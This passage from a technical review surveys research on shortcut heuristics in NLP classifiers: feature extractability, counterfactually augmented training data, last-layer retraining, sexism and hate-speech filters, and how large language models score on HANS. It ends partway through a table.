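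The experiment tested this by comparing how often the network answered "yes" to intended-only cases and to cases with neither feature. If the network only becomes more likely to answer "yes" when the shortcut feature (a 2) is absent, both rates rise together and the difference between them stays the same. The difference stayed flat in the first phase. With more examples, accuracy rose on all four groups at once. No rule that uses only the shortcut can produce that, so the network must have started to use the intended feature. Averaging the two halves of HANS is the same kind of check.

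Shortcut-only examples led to a noisier version of the same two phases, and in the second phase accuracy on intended-only cases lagged far behind the other three groups. For the two hardest features, accuracy on intended-only cases never became high, while accuracy on the other groups became perfect. This pattern matches the rule "yes only if both features are present".

A different analysis of the hardest feature gives slightly different results. When there were equal numbers of shortcut-only sequences and sequences with both features, knowing whether a sequence contained a 2 gave almost no information about the network's answer, and knowing whether it contained the intended feature gave much less than it should. A network that answered "yes" only when both were present would still depend on the 2. Both analyses average over runs with very different numbers of intended-only examples, which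 may explain why they differ.

When the training data for the hardest feature had no intended-only examples, or only ten, adding shortcut-only examples did not change accuracy on intended-only cases, however many were added. When about 1% of the data was intended-only, adding shortcut-only examples could lower that accuracy. Jha and colleagues suspect that in that case the network learned some pattern other than the shortcut, such as particular pairs of numbers, which worked in training but not on the test sequences.

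These results come from a small LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time) trained from scratch. Its task had one shortcut and one intended feature, whereas a language task has many of each. Jha and colleagues saw similar trends when they varied the network's size, the sequence length and the vocabulary, but they ran these checks with a single random seed and only for the hardest feature.

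The starting data also differs from MNLI in having no intended-only examples. About a third of MNLI's training pairs are entailments, and very few of those have full overlap. If the shortcut is full overlap, MNLI already has well over 100,000 intended-only examples, so the worst results, where shortcut-only examples never help, probably don't apply to MNLI. The swap between rules is more relevant, because all of Min and colleagues' sets were below the 1% mark. Even so, BERT did more than switch to answering "non-entailment", since its average over the two halves of the overlap pairs also rose.

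### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

The difficulty of the intended feature made a large difference in these experiments, but a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of it. A probe may reach 99% accuracy on two features but need 100 training examples for one and 800 for the other. Minimum description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov adapted for probing in 2020, takes the amount of training into account.

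The description length is the total number of bits a sender uses to tell a receiver which sentences have the feature. Both have the sentences, but only the sender has the labels, which are sent in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99, and about 6.6 bits at p = 0.01.

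Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and the classifier assigns each correct label a probability of 0.5 until it learns the feature and 0.99 afterward. If it learns the feature after 100 labels, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or 113 bits. If it needs 800 labels, the total is 803 bits. A short description therefore means that the feature has high extractability, which means a model can learn it from few examples.

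The same group's next paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), repeated the number tasks with a slightly different network. The table gives each intended feature's description length in bits, over 200,000 training examples in both cases.

| Intended feature | Jha and colleagues | Lovering and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a 1 | 280 | 290 |
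| Begins with a repeated number | 80,000 | 176,000 |
| First number equals last | 120,000 | 398,000 |
| Identical neighbours anywhere | 250,000 | 242,000 |

The easiest feature is far from the others in both columns, but the two hardest have switched order. Three of the figures exceed 200,000 bits, the number needed to send the labels without any classifier. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the first small blocks, since a confident wrong prediction adds several bits. So the measure separates easy features from hard ones well but doesn't rank the hard ones reliably. Lovering and colleagues also let all of the network's weights change while measuring, so their figures reflect how quickly a model can learn a feature. This is a broader property than how easily the feature can be extracted from the model's fixed representations.

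### Predicting how many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned model's reliance on the shortcut depends on the share of shortcut-only examples in the training data and on relative extractability, which is the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended feature. The higher this ratio, the easier the intended feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and the fewer counterexamples the model should need.

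In the number tasks, the network made no errors on the easiest feature when 0.1% of the data was shortcut-only. For the harder features, it kept making errors until that share was large. All the networks eventually detected the intended feature when the shortcut was also present, but for the harder features they didn't generalize to sequences without the shortcut.

The main experiments used English sentences, and the task was to decide whether each was grammatical. Lovering and colleagues combined three rules of grammar with shortcuts such as sentence length, tense or the presence of a particular word, for a total of 20 datasets. These are three of the combinations:

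| Intended feature | Shortcut feature | Both (grammatical) | Shortcut only (ungrammatical) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun just before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| "Ever" falls within the scope of a negation | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
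| "What" takes the place of a missing object | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then added shortcut-only sentences at rates from 0% to 50%. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and an LSTM whose only pretraining was in its word vectors. For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model was nearly perfect (F-score above 0.99).

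That rate fell as relative extractability rose. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, and between −0.50 and −0.74 for the other three models. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the pretrained models used it without any counterexamples, even though the shortcut predicted the label equally well. T5 needed more counterexamples than the others, perhaps because Lovering and colleagues gave it an output layer that it had not been pretrained to use. The LSTM's results are less informative because it could learn the intended feature on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

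The shortcut's difficulty seems to account for most of the correlation. In an appendix, Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with a related measure, the area under the loss curve. Across the four pretrained models, the correlation with the rate of counterexamples needed was between −0.47 and −0.72 for the difficulty of the shortcut alone, and between 0.04 and 0.49 for that of the intended feature. The second correlation may be weaker because the 20 datasets have only three intended features. Still, the results are better evidence that models give up a difficult shortcut quickly than that they adopt an easy intended feature quickly.

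The English test sets also had no intended-only sentences, which are hard to generate, so a model that answered "grammatical" only when both features were present would have passed. The models had to use the intended feature to separate sentences with both features from shortcut-only ones, so they must have done more than drop the heuristic. Whether they would apply the rule in sentences without the shortcut is unknown. Lovering and colleagues add that they found a correlation but did not show that extractability causes the preference. One could test this by first training a model on a task that makes the intended feature easier to extract, such as parsing.

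### Pretraining changes which features a model prefers

Warstadt and colleagues did test both kinds of counterexample when they compared RoBERTa models with different amounts of pretraining. Their dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. For example, in the task that pairs "-ing" verbs with the word "the", the few counterexamples in the training data include sentences with the right verb form but no "the", and sentences with "the" but the wrong verb form. The test sentences also include both kinds, but they come from different templates.

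Each model's score is the correlation between its answers and the correct labels on these test sentences. A model that always follows the grammatical feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. A model that has dropped the surface feature and learned nothing in its place scores around 0. The score therefore distinguishes dropping the surface feature from learning the grammatical one, two changes that can look the same in a HANS score.

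The same few counterexamples can teach one model the intended rule but only break the heuristic in another. In one task, the grammatical feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title case. With enough counterexamples, the RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million words stopped relying on title case but never learned to rely on the verbs. Those pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words relied on the verbs reliably when 1% of the training examples were counterexamples. The public RoBERTa, which had far more pretraining, needed only 0.1%, or 10 examples in 10,000.

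Most of the models made little use of sentence length as a shortcut, even without counterexamples, but they relied much more on capitalization than on grammar. They also relied more on particular words and word order than on grammar, though less strongly. When the presence of "the" perfectly matched the labels, the public RoBERTa still usually followed the grammatical feature, but none of the models with less pretraining did.

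The comparison between amounts of pretraining is cleanest up to 1 billion words, because Warstadt and colleagues trained those models themselves and tested three for each amount. The public RoBERTa is a single model that was also trained on text from other sources, so its better results may not be due only to the number of words.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a model has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight, it should be possible to fix only the weighting. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with BERT. After ordinary fine-tuning, they discarded the last layer, which turns the model's final representation of a text into a label, and trained a new one on a small held-out set in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They kept the rest of the model fixed,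 so the new layer could only reweight features the model already computed.

On MNLI, the shortcut is a negation word such as "no" or "never" in the hypothesis. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The data are split into six groups by label and presence of negation, and success is measured by accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The held-out data had only 613 entailments with a negation, so a balanced set had 613 pairs from each group, or about 3,700 in all. The researchers averaged the layers they got from ten such sets. The other dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is a mention of a group of people, such as women, Muslims or black people.

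Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran the same procedure in a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the worst group in percent.

| Dataset and source | Ordinary fine-tuning | New last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| MNLI, Izmailov and colleagues | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues (16 overlapping groups) | 55.6 | 70.1 |
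| CivilComments, Izmailov and colleagues (4 groups) | 61.0 | 78.8 |

In the first study, average accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.1% on MNLI, but from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. Izmailov and colleagues also tried group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 73.5% without a new last layer and 73.3% with one, barely higher than ordinary training followed by a new last layer. They conclude that group DRO works mainly by improving the last layer's weights, and that the features underneath are much the same as those from ordinary training.

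The balanced sets contain both shortcut-only counterexamples (entailments with a negation) and intended-only ones (contradictions without a negation). A new layer that ignored negation, or treated it as evidence against contradiction, would do badly on at least one group. The gain on MNLI is therefore fairly good evidence that BERT had learned more about the task than its answers showed.

However, it had learned much of this from MNLI itself. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a new last layer on models that had never been fine-tuned. DeBERTa is a later model related to BERT. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

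| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then a new last layer | New last layer without fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 66.1 | 73.8 | 37.4 |
| BERT-large | 70.6 | 76.6 | 34.4 |
| DeBERTa-base | 80.4 | 82.3 | 58.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 81.2 | 84.8 | 61.8 |

Without fine-tuning, BERT scored close to chance (33%), so training only the last layer on a few thousand balanced examples isn't enough to connect its pretrained knowledge to inference. Ordinary fine-tuning made most of that connection, despite the skewed data. Pretraining mattered too, since a BERT that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after fine-tuning and a new last layer.

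LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how balanced the small set has to be. They compared a held-out set in its natural proportions, one with equal numbers of each label, and one with equal numbers of each group.

| New last layer trained on | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural proportions | 64.6 | 57.6 |
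| Equal labels | 64.7 | 80.4 |
| Equal groups | 70.8 | 81.8 |

On CivilComments, balancing the labels produced nearly all of the gain. Only 11% of the comments are toxic, and a model trained on them calls too few comments toxic. The model did worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, which a model that treated identity words as a sign of toxicity would have classified correctly. Most of the improvement therefore has little to do with breaking that heuristic. MNLI's labels are balanced from the start, and only balancing the groups helped there, so the MNLI result is the one that supports reweighting.

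The choice of examples also matters. LaBonte and colleagues got 73.3% on MNLI by adjusting the last layer on held-out pairs that an earlier version of the model had got wrong. They didn't use the negation groups to pick these pairs, though they did use group labels on a small validation set to choose the settings. Reweighting also has a limit, because a network can discard useful information before its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers and improved accuracy on the worst groups in several benchmarks.

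### Which disagreements extractability settles

Extractability reconciles the results from probes and challenge sets. BERT can represent subjects and objects and still fail to use them on HANS if word overlap is easier to extract and usually gives the right label in the training data. Whether BERT has the relevant knowledge is then a matter of degree, with the Missed Connection and Representational Inadequacy Hypotheses at opposite ends of the scale.

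It also explains why nobody has found a general threshold for the number of counterexamples. In the number tasks, ten counterexamples were enough for the easiest feature and 100,000 were not enough for the hardest. A similar difference in extractability could explain why BERT learns HANS within a few hundred examples and PAWS only with thousands, or why swapped subjects improved so much more than passives. But this is a guess, because none of these studies measured the extractability of the features in HANS or PAWS.

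Extractability makes it less likely that Min and colleagues' inverted pairs taught BERT syntax. A model tends to adopt the most easily extracted rule that fits its data, and counterexamples to one shortcut leave other shortcuts available. The rule "non-entailment if the words are the same but in a different order" fits all the inverted pairs and is probably easier to extract than a rule based on who did what to whom. The added data would need to include entailments with a changed word order, such as correct passives, to rule out this shortcut.

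Researchers still disagree about whether the number of counterexamples matters more or their share of the training set. The lowest rate that Lovering and colleagues tried, 0.1%, meant about 200 examples in the number tasks and two in the English ones, but they didn't vary the size of the training set within a task, so their results can't separate the two. Extractability can't be used to choose between revised examples and new ones, because it compares two named features, and a set of edited film reviews involves dozens that nobody has listed. All of this evidence comes from supervised training, and results may differ under reinforcement learning.

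Extractability is not yet much help in planning an augmentation set either. To measure how extractable the intended feature was in their English datasets, Lovering and colleagues trained models to distinguish sentences with only the shortcut feature from sentences with both features. Anyone with enough counterexamples for that measurement could instead add them to the training data and test the effect.

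## Whether more varied edits make the gains general

Joshi and He attribute the disappointing results of revised examples to editors making the same few kinds of change. If they are right, a wider range of edits should raise accuracy on unedited text. Language models can write many revisions, which makes the idea easier to test, and researchers have tried it on sentiment, NLI, sexism and hate speech.

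### How a program writes a revision

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Their program takes one sentence from a review and writes a new one about the same things with the opposite verdict. In one positive sentence, the writer had to rent a Dreamcast console to play a game and can't wait to buy it for the PS2. The program revises it in four steps:

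1. It looks up the words in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, and lists those it finds, here "Dreamcast" and "PS2". Most are nouns, so the list leaves out the words that express the verdict.
2. It keeps the beginning of the sentence. In one version of the method this is just the first word, and in the other it is the longest opening that a sentiment classifier rates as neutral.
3. It selects a text generator for the new verdict. Howard and colleagues used two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One had further training on positive review sentences only, the other on negative ones only.
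4. It searches for the sentence y with the highest score on the formula below.

p(y | x) − λ · Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

Here x is the opening, p is the selected generator's probability, and Cⱼ is 1 if the sentence contains concept j and 0 if it doesn't. Because λ is large, a sentence that omits a concept is rarely chosen. In the new version of the example, the writer can't recommend the game. An older program that swaps words for their antonyms changed only "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", and the sentence stayed positive.

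The generator makes the new sentiment likely but doesn't guarantee it. When Howard and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 revisions, only about half of those with the longer opening had changed the sentiment. If all the others kept the old sentiment, the labels in the added data were no better than chance, and it is odd that the data helped at all. Some of the failures may have been unclear rather than wrong, and the sample is small. Howard and colleagues suggest filtering the revisions for uses other than training.

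Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, do filter their generated examples. A classifier trained on the original data first identifies the words that most affect its prediction. The program blanks them out, and a text generator fills the gaps to suit a chosen new label. During training, Wen and colleagues penalized the generator for restoring the original words under a wrong label, which raised the rate of successful label changes from 42% to 69%. The classifier then labels each generated example, and the program discards any whose label doesn't match the chosen one.

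This filter probably removes some of the best examples along with the bad ones. The classifier learned from the original data, so it probably relies on the same heuristics. Given a correctly labelled non-entailment pair with full word overlap, it will tend to predict entailment, and the program will discard the pair.

### Machine revisions against human ones

Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 8,173 original sentences, each time adding 2,203 revisions from a single source. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over 30 runs. Kaushik and colleagues collected the human revisions.

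| Test set | No revisions | Antonym swaps | Program, one-word opening | Program, neutral opening | Human revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| IMDb, revised by crowdworkers | 92.1 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| IMDb, revised by experts | 86.9 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| SST-2 (other film reviews) | 90.3 | 89.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Twitter | 77.9 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
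| Yelp | 94.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| Amazon | 90.4 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Outside film reviews, the program's revisions did about as well as human ones on Yelp and Amazon and worse on Twitter. They beat antonym swaps on all three, which fits the idea that larger edits help. But the gains over using no revisions are small. With the neutral opening, they are 0.8 points on Twitter, 1.5 on Amazon and almost nothing on Yelp, and individual runs vary by about as much. The advantage on SST-2 is hard to interpret because the two generators were trained on that dataset, including its test sentences.

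The table also has no comparison with an equal number of new, ordinary examples, which Huang and colleagues included for NLI. It is therefore evidence that larger edits work better than small ones, but not that they work better than collecting more reviews.

Larger edits stop helping at some point. When Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement to include the original's concepts, accuracy fell on every test set except IMDb. When they had several revisions of each sentence to choose from, choosing the closest to the original gave slightly higher accuracy on Twitter and Amazon than choosing the most distant. Increasing the number of revisions from 4,732 to 7,489 kept raising accuracy on the expert-revised reviews, but accuracy on Amazon levelled off.

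The gains on NLI look larger. Wen and colleagues started with 20,000 SNLI pairs and tested on six other sets, including both halves of MNLI's development data and Naik and colleagues' stress tests. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Original pairs | With human revisions | With AutoCAD revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 60.4 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| BERT-large | 67.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
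| RoBERTa-base | 72.1 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.1 | 78.1 | 78.3 |

AutoCAD's lead over human editors may come from quantity, since it could revise most of the 20,000 pairs, whereas people had revised only about 1,700. Rewording the originals without changing their labels did little for BERT-base, which averaged between 59.4% and 61.0%. Wen and colleagues didn't try adding ordinary SNLI pairs, though more than half a million were available.

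### The same editor with and without borrowed words

A cleaner test of variety would keep the editor and the number of edits fixed and change only how varied the edits are. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) came close to this. Its system searches several million pieces of text for a passage that relates to the original but points to a different label. It then gives the main words from that passage to GPT-3, along with four worked examples, as material for the edit. Dixit and colleagues also had GPT-3 edit the same pairs without the borrowed words. They added about 9,500 examples from one source at a time to MNLI and trained DeBERTa on each combined set.

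| Added to MNLI | HANS | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68.2 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3 edits without borrowed words | 64.4 | 82.7 |
| Retrieved passages without editing | 66.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-3 edits with borrowed words | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| New machine-written pairs, checked by people | 70.9 | 84.9 |

Without borrowed words, GPT-3 tended to make much the same kinds of edits as human editors. To contradict a statement that someone's taxes are $135, it wrote that they are not $135. With borrowed words, it wrote that they are probably over $135. An automatic count found 1,400 negation edits without borrowed words and 691 with them. The edits made without borrowed words further encourage a model to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, and they lowered accuracy on HANS.

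This is the best evidence here that variety matters, but borrowed words don't always help. When Dixit and colleagues replaced their trained search with ordinary keyword matching, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%, lower than with no borrowed words. New pairs that weren't edits of old ones (last row of the table) gained 2.7 points on HANS and did slightly better than the varied edits on SNLI, so the results still don't show a clear advantage for edits over new examples.

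For sentiment, Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 revisions to the IMDb reviews. The varied machine edits gave higher accuracy than human edits on SST-2 (90.8% against 88.2%) and tweets (78.1% against 75.8%), but lower accuracy on expert-revised reviews. They also tried adding 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews, which lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 84.6% to 73.2%. That is a surprisingly large drop for a small amount of correctly labelled data, so this control is hard to trust.

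Another possible remedy is to change the training instead of the edits. Fan and colleagues added one constraint that favours features useful in both the original and the revised data, and another that uses the similarity between each original example and its revision. They used existing revisions and report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on outside data.

### How often the new label is wrong

Dixit and colleagues checked 100 revisions for each task and found wrong labels in 41% of the reviews and 40% of the NLI pairs. The added data made up only 3% to 7% of the training set, which limits the effect of these errors, but error rates this high are common.

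Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human editors with three programs (ChatGPT, the smaller open model Flan-T5, and the GPT-2-based Polyjuice) on sexism and hate speech. Two of the researchers labelled 100 revisions from each program for each task without seeing the originals. ChatGPT failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism revisions and 42% of the hate-speech ones. Based on the overall totals, the other two programs together failed in about 79% of the sexism revisions and 84% of the hate-speech ones. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in a sentence about men's and women's willingness to take risks, but the result was still a stereotype.

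| Editor | Text | Wrong or unchanged labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with concept constraints (Howard and colleagues) | reviews | about 50% |
| GPT-3 with borrowed words (Dixit and colleagues) | reviews / NLI | 41% / 40% |
| ChatGPT (Sen and colleagues) | sexism / hate speech | 14% / 42% |
| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice (Sen and colleagues) | sexism / hate speech | 79% / 84% |

Newer models don't necessarily do better, since the three that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed about half the time in English.

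RoBERTa did better on outside data when trained on ChatGPT's revisions than on those of the other two programs. Human revisions were still best for hate speech, and a mix of human and machine revisions was best for sexism. Sen and colleagues conclude that people need to check machine-written labels. The human editors' advantage can't come from making bigger edits, because ChatGPT changed about 12 to 15 words on average, compared with 2 to 7 for people.

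### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, sorted human revisions of sexist and hateful texts into two kinds. The first changes the target of the remark, as when an editor makes "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". The second keeps the target and changes something else, for example by adding a negation or softening the language. About 79% of the sexism revisions changed a gender word, but only 23% of the hate-speech revisions changed an identity term.

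Replacing some of the original training texts with revisions lowered BERT's F1 score on texts from the same source, from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. On texts from other sources, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. When revisions made up a fifth or less of the training data, revisions that changed the target worked best for sexism, while a mixture of both kinds of revision worked best for hate speech.

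A higher F1 score can hide a change in the kind of mistake a classifier makes. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) looked at texts that mention gender or identity, where a false alarm may silence the people a filter should protect. They used tweets with such words and HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases that includes many harmless ones. The table below shows BERT's error rates in percent. The last column averages the two before it, for the same reason as averaging the two halves of HANS.

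| Task and test | Training data | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexism, tweets | originals | 16 | 64 | 40 |
| Sexism, tweets | with revisions | 37 | 33 | 35 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | originals | 32 | 57 | 44.5 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | with revisions | 49 | 41 | 45 |
| Hate speech, tweets | originals | 36 | 44 | 40 |
| Hate speech, tweets | with revisions | 43 | 24 | 33.5 |
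| Hate speech, HateCheck | originals | 24 | 35 | 29.5 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | with revisions | 8 | 13 | 10.5 |

False alarms rose in three of the four comparisons. On the tweets, the classifiers improved overall but wrongly flagged more harmless posts. For sexism on HateCheck, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53, but the average error didn't fall, so the classifier had only become more likely to flag texts about women.

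The way editors changed the texts explains much of this. In the sport example, the two sentences differ only in their subject, "Females" or "AI". The words "should not commentate on sport" occur under both labels, so they look irrelevant. The gender word occurs only in the sexist version, so a model trained on many such pairs can learn that mentioning women makes a text sexist. But the first sentence is sexist because it combines that group with that claim. A third version, "Females should commentate on sport", would break the heuristic, because it keeps the gender word and is harmless. The sexism data couldn't correct this well, since every revision turned a sexist text into a harmless one, usually by changing a gender word.

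Results by type of edit support this account. On HateCheck, models trained only on revisions that changed the target raised the most false alarms for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing in the other kind of revision reduced false alarms without lowering F1. The one large success in the table also fits, since more than half of the hate-speech revisions changed an emotional word and the retrained model stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". For hate speech, at least, more varied editing fixed a fault that narrow editing had caused.

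### Searching for the shortcuts first

*UNMASK* describes a system that looks for a classifier's shortcut features directly, so it doesn't depend on varied edits happening to cover them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can run on the whole dataset. The system keeps any pattern that predicts a label in two separate parts of the data, then uses generated edits to check whether the classifier relies on it. Unlike the revisions discussed so far, these edits should remove the pattern and leave the label unchanged, which seems easier. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their label.

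The system found ten patterns in MNLI, including several forms of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data does not by itself show that a model uses it. For sentiment, the system tested 13 word patterns, and BERT relied on none of them as shortcuts. This makes sense because most were words that express the verdict.

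The researchers used the patterns to sort the original training examples into groups, then balanced or reweighted the groups, rather than retraining the classifiers on the edits. The most successful method for HANS gave more weight to examples in which a pattern and its usual label don't occur together, and trained BERT alongside a weak model that used only the patterns. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on SNLI stayed at 80%, so even a broad search for shortcuts improved accuracy on the challenge set without improving it on ordinary pairs from another dataset.

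Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups worked best on the CivilComments data. It raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with human-labelled groups. But compared with using a list of individual words, combining the patterns with a weak model made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identity groups and less accurate on toxic ones, which is the reverse of the problem with sexism revisions.

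### Can a dataset be balanced completely?

One could keep adding varied examples until no single word predicts the label, which is the ideal in Gardner and colleagues' account of competency problems. Joshi and colleagues cite Schwartz and Stanovsky's 2022 objections that such a balance is hard to achieve in practice and that balancing one feature can unbalance others.

Suppose a dataset has 90 positive reviews that say "good", 10 negative ones that say "not good", 90 negative ones that say "bad" and 10 positive ones that say "not bad". The word "not" is balanced, but "good" and "bad" aren't. The table shows how many negative and positive reviews contain each word as someone tries to balance them.

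| Word | At the start | After adding 80 "not good" | After also adding 80 "not bad" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 10 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| bad | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 90 |
| not | 10 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 90 |

Balancing "good" turns "not" into a sign of a negative review, and fixing that takes another 80 examples. By then, half of the reviews contain a negation, which is very unlike ordinary writing. The phrase "not good" also still always predicts a negative label, although a reviewer could call a film "not good but superb". Two-word phrases could be balanced next, then longer ones, but if no phrase of any length predicted the label, a model would have nothing to learn from.

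Joshi and colleagues also doubt that complete balance is the right goal, because a model needs the word "not" to detect that "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about growth.

They tested this by removing information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representations. Accuracy dropped sharply on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, where the heuristic fails. Removing information about a meaningless pair of exclamation marks made little difference. They also measured how easily each feature could be extracted after training on balanced data, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. The score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, but the score for word overlap barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Balancing had made the model discard the useless feature but keep word overlap, which it needs in combination with other features.

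On this account, balancing helps with features like negation and overlap mainly because it gives more weight to rare combinations, such as a double negation in a positive review. That works only if the data contains enough such examples. Entailments with a negation were already scarce when Kirichenko and colleagues balanced MNLI for negation alone.

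## Whether large language models still use these heuristics

Unlike BERT, a large language model can answer an inference question from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Published scores suggest that prompted models wrongly predict entailment because of word overlap much less often than BERT did, but that fine-tuning them on ordinary NLI data can still produce these errors.

### HANS scores from 2024 to 2026

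HANS is now rarely used to test new models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper reported any NLI benchmark. The table below gives accuracy scores, in percent, from separate studies. None is for a leading model of late 2026.

| Model | How the researchers used it | All of HANS | Entailment | Non-entailment |
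| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | prompt without examples | 82 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 3 1B | prompt with a few examples | 52.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

The GPT-4o result comes from *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, where Min and colleagues asked the model whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise and had it answer "yes" or "no". Adding five examples to the prompt did not change the score.

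The paper doesn't split the score by label, but another result helps estimate how many non-entailed pairs GPT-4o wrongly accepted. When a graph of each sentence's meaning was added to the prompt, accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, and GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times. If the test used all 30,000 pairs, about 1,500 more answers were right, so roughly nine in ten of the extra "no" answers must have been correct. Without the graphs, then, GPT-4o had wrongly accepted at least a tenth of the non-entailed pairs. It can't have accepted much more than a third, because it made only about 5,400 errors in total. In the same paper, BERT answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS. On MNLI, however, the graphs lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 91% to 75%.

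Models that have only been through pretraining need at least one example to do well on HANS. Madaan and colleagues tested six of these models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 405B, by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters in a multiple-choice question. All six did poorly without examples and much better with one, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported the same pattern for an earlier model with 530 billion parameters. One example is hardly enough to teach a model grammar, so the models probably score poorly without examples more because the task is unclear than because they rely on word overlap. Memorized test data doesn't explain the good scores, as Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data they checked.

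Very small models still do badly. The Gemma score comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which also describes an attempt to raise it without training. The researchers located attention heads (components that move information between words) that help the model link a word like "what" to the gap it fills later in the sentence. Multiplying these heads' output by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. The gain is small, and because the results aren't split by label, it could come from a change in how often the model outputs "no".

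A related heuristic, accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, shows how much models now differ. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares models' answers on syllogisms both with logical validity and with the plausibility of the conclusion. These are the percentages of answers that agree with each:

| Model | Agrees with validity | Agrees with plausibility |
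| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 51.6 |
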